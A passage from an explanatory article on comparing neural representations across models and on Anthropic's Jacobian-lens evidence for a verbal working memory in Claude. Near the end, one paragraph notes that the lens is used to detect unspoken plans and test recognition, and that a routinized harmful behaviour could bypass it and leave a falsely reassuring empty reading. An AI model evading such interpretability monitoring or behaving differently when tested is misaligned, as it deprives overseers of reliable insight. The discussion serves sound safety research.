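The overlap is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Each sentence has only four possible neighbours, so if the two models were unrelated, each of its two neighbours in model A would have a 2 in 4 chance of also being a neighbour in model B, and the expected overlap would be 0.5. Of the 120 ways to assign model B's five positions to the sentences, 16 give an overlap of 0.8 or more, so the result is not good evidence that the models agree. The expected overlap for unrelated models is k / (n − 1) with k neighbours among n texts, which falls to about 0.01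 for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts.

### Fitting a map between models

A more direct approach is to look for the transformation that turns X into Y. Orthogonal Procrustes, the strictest common version, allows only a rotation or reflection W:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is a standard decomposition of XᵀY into two rotations and a stretch. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so if it works on new texts, the two arrangements must already have had nearly the same shape. An affine map, which multiplies by any matrix and adds a constant, can also stretch some directions and flatten others, so its success is weaker evidence that the shapes match. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), a study of models trained on astronomical images, distinguishes between arrangements that become more similar as models grow and arrangements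 that stay different but become easier to translate with a fitted map.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations once they have been translated. The researcher runs the first layers of model A, applies a small fitted map, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of model B. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) measures the stitching penalty, which is how much higher the combined model's error is than B's. A low penalty doesn't prove that the representations match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched small image networks and found that late layers of one could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the map learns to produce activations that differ from the receiving network's usual ones but still lead to the right output.

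Researchers can compare two models' features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model, running both on the same text, and pairing the features whose activity is most strongly correlated. A poor match is hard to interpret because two SAEs can differ even when trained on the same model. Researchers can instead train one dictionary for several models at once.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

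In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT generalized from scattered results of this kind. They proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that they converge more as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, images and captions are the shadows, and a good enough model of either will recover the same reality behind them.

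"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mostly compares models by their nearest neighbours, meaning which items each model represents as most similar. It tested 78 vision models on photographs of places and grouped them by how many other visual tasks they did well. The most capable models arranged the photographs alike, while the weaker ones differed from one another. The paper then compared vision models given Wikipedia images with language models given the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of a vision model, in a roughly linear relationship. Language models that aligned more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

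Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge partly because each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for a model with many tasks. Another cause they proposed is capacity. If there is a best representation, two small models may both be unable to express it and end up with different substitutes, while two large ones can both reach it. They also noted that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a model of touch and a model of vision needn't end up with identical representations.

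Philosophical critics object to the inference that models whose representations agree have captured reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may reflect the growing space of possible spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about, perhaps based on how the model uses it. The weaker claim that models share statistical structure avoids metaphysical claims about reality, but it still depends on what the similarity scores mean.

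### Correcting the scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), a reanalysis from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, identifies two biases that make larger models look more alike than smaller ones. The work appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, the researchers began by asking why a measure should report any similarity between two random, independent models.

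Width biases CKA upward. If two sets of activations are independent, the products in YᵀX should cancel on average, but with a finite number of texts, n, they don't cancel exactly. CKA squares the remainders and adds them up, and longer activations produce more of them. Under simple assumptions, the expected total for activations of lengths p and q is pq / (n − 1), and after normalisation the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to activation length divided by n. In the original image and caption data, n was 1,024 and this ratio ran from 0.19 to 8, so the widest activations were about 8,000 numbers long.

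Researchers often don't know which layers of two models to compare, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. This biases the score upward for deeper models, because they have more pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of a few.

To remove both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing, so that each caption goes with the wrong image, and recompute the score many times. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, then the corrected score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

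corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For the five sentences, τ is 0.8 and the corrected score is 0. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the correction also takes the maximum over layers in every shuffle.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with the language models drawn from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs matched more closely on which items were neighbours, but a version of CKA that responds to the distances between close neighbours showed no alignment. A comparison of language models with video models gave the same pattern.

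Gröger and colleagues call the remaining claim, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the original hypothesis and follows from it, since models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. They write that the global trend "largely disappears", which is fairer than saying it vanished, since a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found something similar when it required models to agree on distances as well as on relations. Larger vision models generally aligned more under a tolerant criterion, but alignment approached zero as the criterion became strict.

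Even the neighbour result depends on how many items there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the test set from 1,024 items to about a million and found that the link between a language model's capability and its alignment with vision became much weaker. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be other dogs. Among a million items, they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, which a caption rarely mentions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that adding items while keeping k, the number of neighbours compared, fixed always restricts the comparison to closer neighbours, so at least part of the drop occurs because the test requires finer distinctions. Both can be true. Models of images and of text share a coarse arrangement, but so far there is little evidence that they share a fine one.

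### Moving features from one language model to another

Researchers can apply a stricter test than a similarity score to language models by taking something found in one model and seeing whether it works in another.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The pairs were Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium), and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters). They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when one failed to undo the other.

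They describe the stitched models as predicting text nearly as well as the originals, which fits GPT-2 best. Joining the early layers of GPT-2 small to the late layers of GPT-2 medium gave a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and somewhat worse than GPT-2 medium (2.77). Gemma did much worse. Stitching the 2B model into the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, against 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, compared with about 11 for the 9B model alone. Sending activations from a small model to a large one and back barely worsened predictions, but this is weak evidence of similarity, because the larger space can hold a copy of the smaller one even if the two models represent things differently.

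Individual directions often still worked when transferred from one model to another. Probes from Pythia 70M worked on Pythia 160M in most of eight classification tasks. Steering vectors that made one Gemma model answer in another language also worked on average in the other Gemma model, but they transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

Chen and colleagues also examined which SAE features transferred between models. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but changing the content, such as turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic otherwise. In GPT-2, structural features transferred more consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. The models in each pair shared training data and a tokenizer, so the results don't show that features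 would transfer between models from different companies.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one shared dictionary of features on four base models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with about one billion parameters. Because these models split text into different tokens, an alignment program finds stretches of text that end at a token boundary in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so feature 500, for example, has one direction in Qwen and another in Llama. For half of training, all four models jointly determine which features are active for a stretch of text. For the other half, one randomly chosen model determines them for all four, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

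The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, slightly less than the 83.1% explained by four separate SAEs. Its features' activity correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as that of features from separate SAEs that the team matched afterwards. The dictionary could also encode an activation from one model and decode it into another. For example, features active in Llama explained 74.6% of the variance in Qwen's activations.

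The high correlation comes partly from the method, because the training loss rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models. The reconstruction of Qwen's activations from Llama's is still informative because it held on text outside the training set. It shows that the information in Llama's activations largely determines the information in Qwen's for the same passage. The result leaves open whether the two models use that information in the same way.

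Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared rankings instead of using maps. He tested two code models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, he wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 that only contained the same word, for example in a comment. He counted a neuron as specific to the construct if it was active in all the prompts that used the construct but not in the others.

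The constructs with the most specific neurons were largely the same in both models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the processing was in different layers, with the share of specific neurons peaking around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek for both programming languages. Wilam concludes that content is universal but its organisation isn't.

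His own analysis suggests that keyword ambiguity may explain some of the agreement. A construct gets a low score when its keyword is ambiguous, and "for" is equally ambiguous in both tests because the models received the same prompts. Some of the shared ranking may therefore come from the programming languages and the test rather than from anything both models learned. The layer difference may also have a technical cause, since he used one activation threshold for both models and their activations may differ in scale. Researchers who want to reuse a result on another model would still be wise to search for the right layer again.

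The most convincing transfer is between models that had almost no chance to learn their representations from shared data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) used models each trained on a single language, with separate texts and vocabularies. The main experiments covered nine languages with 125-million-parameter models. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training data.

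When two models read translations of the same sentences, their centered kernel alignment (CKA) in the last layer averaged 0.78. Shuffling the sentences so that the pairs were no longer translations lowered the average to 0.17. This comparison controls for the width bias in CKA. Scores were higher for related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than for unrelated ones, such as Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Five models of about one billion parameters from different research groups averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

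For the smaller models, the team also fitted a rotation on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. In 88.7% of cases, the rotated activation of a sentence was closer to its translation than to any other sentence in the test set. Without the rotation, this happened 0.2% of the time. An affine map reproduced the activations more accurately but found the right translation less often, in 81.4% of cases. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a rotation preserves angles, which the search for the closest sentence depends on.

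They then used the rotation to patch activations from one model into another. They gave the English model the prompt "The capital of France is", rotated its activation for "France", and inserted the result into the German model as it processed the same kind of sentence about another country. This raised the probability of the English prompt's capital, here Paris, in 85% of cases. Patching with the German model's own activation for France did so in 98% of cases, and patching with random vectors with the same overall statistics did so in about half. Across five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the rotation succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

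Zhou and colleagues write that patching flips the German model's answer, but their score counts any increase in probability, so the original answer may still have been the more probable one in many of these cases. They also chose the layers that gave the best results for each language. Even so, they fitted the rotation to whole sentences, with no examples of capitals, and the receiving model responded to the content they inserted. This result is much harder to explain as a measurement artefact than a high CKA is.

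### Similar representations and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that models share their representations of a problem but not their reasoning about it. They compared 16 models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions.

The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). One would expect the reverse if capable models converge because they represent reality correctly. The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, but negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models converge on arithmetic because there are few correct ways to do it, but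 they say this explanation needs independent testing.

They also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They take the drop to mean that models agree on the input and diverge when producing the output. However, the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. All the activations came from the last token of the problem, before the models had written anything, so these figures don't measure how similar the models are while writing out an argument.

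The main evidence for the claim about reasoning comes from the ablations. A probe trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on another model. Usama and Chang then removed the part of each model's activations that such a probe relies on. This changed only 1.5% of answers in the initial test and 5.5% in a larger test with eight models. They call the shared information epiphenomenal, meaning it is present but has almost no effect.

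The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion. The probe was 66% accurate, barely better than the 62.9% one would get by always guessing the more common outcome, so there was little shared information to remove. That information was also about whether the model would be right, not what its answer would be, so removing it need not change the answer. To show that shared representations play no part in an answer, one would have to remove the ones that carry its content, such as the quantities in an arithmetic problem. Usama and Chang report no comparison with removing a random direction, and don't test whether a new probe could still predict correctness after the removal. When they switched off whole attention heads, up to 63% of answers changed in one model, but as they say, that disrupts far more than information about correctness.

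Two of their other measurements are stronger evidence against reading too much into CKA. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906), so the score doesn't track whether models agree on an answer. Untrained networks with random parameters also scored as more alike than trained ones, both on CKA (0.864 against 0.612) and on neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435).

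The result for random networks shows that correcting for chance by shuffling is not enough. Shuffling tests whether two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, and two untrained transformers can do so just because they receive the same text. An overlap of 0.592 with five neighbours among 800 problems is nearly a hundred times the chance level, and the shuffling correction would not remove it. The comparison of captions with images is less exposed to this problem because the two models receive different inputs. Comparisons of two language models on the same text need an untrained pair as a second baseline.

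Researchers could extend Zhou and colleagues' patching experiment to test the claim about reasoning. They would take an intermediate result from one model partway through a problem, translate it into a second model's coordinates, and see whether the second model continues from the new value. Usama and Chang's ablations do not show whether it would.

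## Anthropic's evidence that Claude keeps unspoken words in a working memory

The central experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also replaces an intermediate result partway through a problem, but within a single model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claim that Claude keeps a small, changing set of unspoken words in its middle layers and reasons with them. The title refers to global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which many specialised brain systems work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. The team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and its results don't depend on the answer.

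### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, derives its list of words from the effects of small changes to an activation. A change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. For very small changes, this relation is nearly linear, so a matrix of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, can describe it. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes with one number in the original activation.

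Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix on one thousand passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. They then averaged over passages, over starting positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onward:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

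Here norm rescales the result, W_U is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the vocabulary by score gives a short list of words.

The three-number model from earlier shows what the extra matrix, J_ℓ, does. Its output matrix contains (2, 0, 1) for "le" and (0, 2, 0) for "the". Suppose the layers after ℓ, on average, swap the first two numbers of an activation and leave the third alone. For the activation (0.5, 2, 1), the logit lens gives "le" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 4. Multiplying by J_ℓ first turns the activation into (2, 0.5, 1), which, leaving out the rescaling, gives "le" a score of 5 and "the" a score of 1. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged.

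The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single passage mixes effects specific to that passage with a pattern's general tendency to promote a word. A pattern for "spider" might promote "eight" in a passage about legs and "web" in a passage about attics. Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages shrinks these effects, while the general tendency to promote "spider" remains. Even with only ten passages, the lens outperformed the methods it was compared with. For Sonnet 4.5, the team stopped the calculation one layer short of the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

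Researchers train the tuned lens, one of those alternatives, to match the model's final prediction, so it predicts the output well but shows the preceding steps poorly. One question required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on and the logit lens gave word fragments until more than halfway through the network. The team also assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably in all six. However, it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. *J-Space* reports a similar comparison on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The word "spider" topped the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24 of 34 but became visible in the logit lens only after layer 26.

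### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is the token's row in the product W_U J_ℓ. There are more of these vectors than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of them can usually produce any activation. A definition that allowed every combination would then not rule out any activation.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set nearest to it, which they approximate with a search algorithm, and the remainder is what is left over. They call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary, and it varies between experiments, so "in the J-space" doesn't always mean exactly the same thing.

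To swap "soccer" and "rugby", for example, they measure how much of the activation lies along each word's J-lens vector and exchange the two amounts. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Reports and the circularity objection

This evidence is partly circular. The team built the lens from effects on output, so it had to find content that Claude can put into words. Claude naming rugby after a swap is therefore close to guaranteed. Gurnee and colleagues expected some relationship like this for that reason, and *J-Space* calls it unsurprising by itself. But the way the lens was built doesn't guarantee that the same vectors respond to instructions, or that Claude uses them in calculations whose answer is a different word.

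The team first tried to show that the J-space plays a special role even in Claude's reports. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it, and they swapped that item for one outside the model's ten most likely answers. When they used J-lens vectors for the swap, the new item became one of the five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then made concept vectors without the lens, by recording the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of such a vector accounts for only 6 to 7% of its variance, but swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The success rate for the rest fell to zero when the team also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, which stopped later layers from writing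 the concept back into the J-space.

The team rescaled the changes to the same size before measuring these percentages. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling enlarged it roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that J-space directions affect reports much more than other directions do at equal strength, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. The J-space part was also likely to have the larger effect because the lens selects directions by their effect on output.

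In another test, the researchers told Claude that they might inject a thought and asked what it detected. While Claude read the question, they added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning". Claude reported the injected concept in most trials. The vector didn't make Claude say the word earlier in its reply, so the effect depended on the question and wasn't just a constant push towards that word.

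The result of another test is harder to explain by how the vectors are constructed. The team wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as expected. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected naming, but when the task was to avoid the country, Claude wrongly said "France" about five times as often. This happened even though the vector promotes the word "France" on average, so Claude was presumably using it to keep track of what to avoid. Across the 63 items, removing the vector of another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect.

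### Holding a concept in mind

The team tested whether Claude, like people, can keep something in mind while doing an unrelated task. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers and listed words such as "thinking" and "imagery" at others. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the sentence Claude was copying.

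The target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction, but this baseline makes the effect look more like deliberate control than it is. In the fruit and arithmetic tasks, just mentioning the target in the prompt brought it to the top of the lens almost as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it, so much of the effect could be priming. Telling Claude not to think about a concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. There is better evidence that Claude can suppress a concept, because all the Claude models tested showed the concept much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task.

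The team also checked whether instructions change the part of the activation outside the J-space. In one task, Claude read a JavaScript function and was told to imagine it was Python. Across this and three similar tasks, the instruction typically raised the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations. A probe for the real property, with its J-space part removed, moved by no more than about one standard deviation, compared with three to six for text that really had the property. Priming may again explain the rise in the lens, since the instruction contained the word "Python", but the word entered the J-space with little change to how Claude represented the code itself.

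In another experiment, Claude read the same passage after being asked either what the next word would be or what part of speech it would be. The next word had to be an adjective, and Claude predicted one. "Adjective" appeared in the lens only after the second question. That question didn't contain the word, so priming by the exact word can't explain the result. Claude was using the grammatical property in both cases, but its name entered the J-space only when the task required it.

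### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The multi-step questions are the most direct evidence against the circularity objection, because the researchers swap a word other than the one Claude says. They tested 50 questions like the earlier one about the spider's legs. When they swapped the intermediate concept, the answer matching the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

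The team found that swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "eight" for "six". This is evidence against the possibility that a trace of "six" in the "ant" vector changes the answer, because both swaps should then work at the same layers.

Anthropic also repeated the swaps with directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, it averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of these directions held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Across 90 questions, swapping only that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the team held the concept's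 J-space coordinates fixed. The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

The most convincing case is a calculation with several steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, the lens's top-ranked number was 21 about 71% of the way through the network, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. The team also swapped intermediate results inside Sonnet 4.5 during the same calculation. Replacing 21 with 63 made the top answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it 70, which is 63 + 7. In both cases, later layers applied the remaining steps to the new number. If the swaps had only pushed Claude towards saying a certain number, both would have produced the same answer.

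Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that Claude performs the first addition outside the J-space. The 2 never appeared as a number either. Claude seems to have combined it with the multiplication sign into a single concept, "doubled". Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also changed the answer to 70.

### One concept in many questions

In global workspace theory, many systems can use the same piece of information. To test for this in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues replaced its internal representation of "France" with that of "China", making the same swap in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If Claude used a separate copy of "France" for each type of question, the same swap would not have changed all three answers.

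The full test applied four functions to each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words). The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled its strength. France is a favourable example because, at normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. The team considers two explanations for the results with number words. Claude may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside a workspace but along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for those words. The long calculation offers some support for the first explanation, since numbers Claude had computed could be swapped but two of the numbers it had read could not. The claim that Claude reuses one concept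 for many purposes is therefore well supported for countries but only partly supported for other concepts.

### What continues without the J-space

The Spanish passage described earlier, which Claude continued in Spanish after a swap to "French", was one of eight. The word for the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often across tasks, but swapping it affected only some of them. The swap changed Claude's answer when it was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language, but Claude still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

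Another property, line length, appeared in the lens only in some tasks. Claude can continue text that has a fixed line width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in a line. No numbers appeared in the lens while Claude continued such text. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When asked only for the first letter of the number, Claude answered F, and the same swap changed the answer to S. Numbers appeared most often in this last task, although Claude never said one. The swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines, but this result is less informative than the absence of numbers in the lens, which left little to swap.

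To find out what depends on the J-space in general, the team suppressed it by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. It kept the vectors for the ten words Claude was most likely to say next, so that the suppression would impair reasoning rather than speech. Ordinary text prediction worsened much less than performance on multi-step questions, where the strongest version of the suppression reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

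The team then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even under the strongest suppression, it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and whether sentences were acceptable, and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

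Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. TriviaQA doesn't fit well, since many trivia questions only require recalling a fact, which they elsewhere describe as automatic. In most of the tasks Claude could still do, it chose among given options or copied from a text, whereas in those it failed, it had to produce the words itself. The suppression may have damaged planned output as well as reasoning, because the lens covers words that Claude may say several tokens later and the exemption protected only the next one. But on school mathematics problems, Claude did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, even though this meant producing far more words. That is evidence against damaged output being the full explanation.

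### Where the J-space operates and how much it holds

The team numbers layers by their percentage depth in the network. Below about layer 38, the lens mostly returns noise. From there to about layer 92, it shows concepts that often persist from one token to the next, and in the last layers it shows the upcoming word. Measured by centred kernel alignment, the similarities among J-lens vectors also divide the layers into three blocks at roughly these points.

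All of these measurements use the lens, so the weak signal in early layers could be a fault of the lens. Another experiment compared activations directly, without the lens. The team replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of the numerical inputs for two countries, and gradually changed the weights. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed near one of them and then switched abruptly. The change at that depth therefore doesn't depend on the lens, but earlier layers could still contain reportable concepts in a format that the lens can't read.

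The estimate of capacity comes from adding J-lens vectors one at a time to a reconstruction of an activation. In the median case, after about 25 vectors, adding another improved the reconstruction less than it would have if the directions were random. Together, the vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions did. The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because one word can activate the vectors for several related words. After Claude read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine".

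Lists of words give a better idea of the limit. When Claude read 80 unrelated words, only about six of those it had already read were present at any moment across all the layers in the band, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few, including words Claude had not yet reached, so it was evidently representing the category itself. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

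Calculation leaves less room for other content than holding a concept does. Claude could keep fruits and farm animals in mind together, and the two appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When it held one concept while doing arithmetic, the concept and the computed answer almost never appeared at the same token.

### Links to the model's weights

A shared workspace should connect strongly to the rest of the network. To test this, the team measured how much the next MLP amplifies different directions. It amplified J-lens vectors up to roughly ten times as much as random directions, while it amplified the directions that single neurons write in only about as much as random ones.

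Some of this follows from the definition of J_ℓ. It is calculated by passing small changes through the later layers, so directions that strongly affect the output will tend to be ones to which those layers respond. Connections from earlier layers don't enter the calculation, so they are better evidence. The team found that neurons also write along J-space directions more than along others, particularly in the later part of the band. The size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Anthropic gives a factor of about a hundred for some parts of the network, but when the team compared J-lens vectors with an equal number of neuron directions, 60 to 65% of neurons matched a J-lens vector best, against 50% expected by chance.

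Attention heads move information between positions. To test their role, the team switched off the 1% of heads in the band that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Claude's success at reporting an injected thought fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. So the selected heads matter a great deal for carrying this content to later positions, but very little for ordinary prediction.

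### Limits of the lens and of the comparison with the brain

Because the lens lists only single tokens, longer words appear as fragments, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues suspect this explains some of the failed swaps, and sketch extensions for longer words and phrases. The list is also unordered, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, it doesn't show how Claude relates them. At some positions the top words make no sense to a human reader, and the team doesn't know whether they are noise or content nobody has recognised.

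The experiments don't identify how a concept enters the J-space, and the team can't predict which tasks will require it. The team also drew the boundary between reasoning and preparing to speak after looking at the data. These gaps matter because Anthropic uses the lens in safety work to look for unspoken plans and signs that Claude has recognised a test. A harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. In that case, an empty list from the lens would be falsely reassuring.

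The comparison with the brain is about function more than structure. Global workspace theory describes separate specialised processors and signals that circulate in loops. A transformer has no clearly separate processors, and within a single pass information moves only forward through the layers. To extend its reasoning beyond that pass, Claude has to write text and read it back. But it can use attention to retrieve what it computed at any earlier position, while human working memory fades within seconds. The J-space also consists almost entirely of words, while human thoughts include images, sounds and planned movements. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, add that the theory predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with all of Claude's other processing.

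## Tests of the working-memory finding by other groups and on other models

Anthropic invited Nanda to review a draft of its workspace paper, which let him try the J-lens on Qwen before publication. He worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he supervises in the MATS training programme, and reports the results in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Other groups have since fitted the lens to more models, proposed corrections to it, and in one case found that it did worse than the older logit lens. Much of this work is only months old and has appeared as blog posts or preprints.

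### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda's team computed their lens from 25 passages of 128 tokens, while Anthropic had used a thousand passages. The team left out the first four tokens of each passage because their activations are unusually large. They also wrote new test questions that Qwen could answer, since it is weaker than Claude.

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | New item among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials | Weak but positive effect |
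| Grouping layers by the similarity of their J-lens vectors | Three blocks | Four or five blocks, partly overlapping |
| Holding a concept in mind during another task | Target concept appeared in the lens | Moderate success |
| Finding the English concept behind a foreign prompt, or the right word behind a typo | J-lens better than the other lenses | Matched |
| Swapping the intermediate concept in a multi-step question | Changed the answer as intended in 54 to 70% of trials | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself worked better |
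| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Later steps used the swapped number | Failed |
| Planned words in poems | Swaps changed the line | Failed |

Nanda concludes that he has replicated the core claims. That seems fair for the claim that the lens can read unspoken concepts in a model Anthropic didn't build, but it is generous for the claim that the model reasons with them. In Claude, the best evidence for such reasoning came from arithmetic and multi-step questions. On Qwen, the arithmetic failed and the multi-step result was ambiguous. Nanda suspects that his team made errors or that Qwen is less capable, and either could be the reason. The team also counted a test on implied concepts as a success despite poor scores, because it had accepted only one answer per prompt and found related words ranked high when it inspected the results. This is reasonable, but the team made that judgement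 after seeing the results.

The multi-step result is ambiguous because a country and its capital may have related directions. Suppose the direction for a capital is the direction for its country plus a fixed "capital city" direction c:

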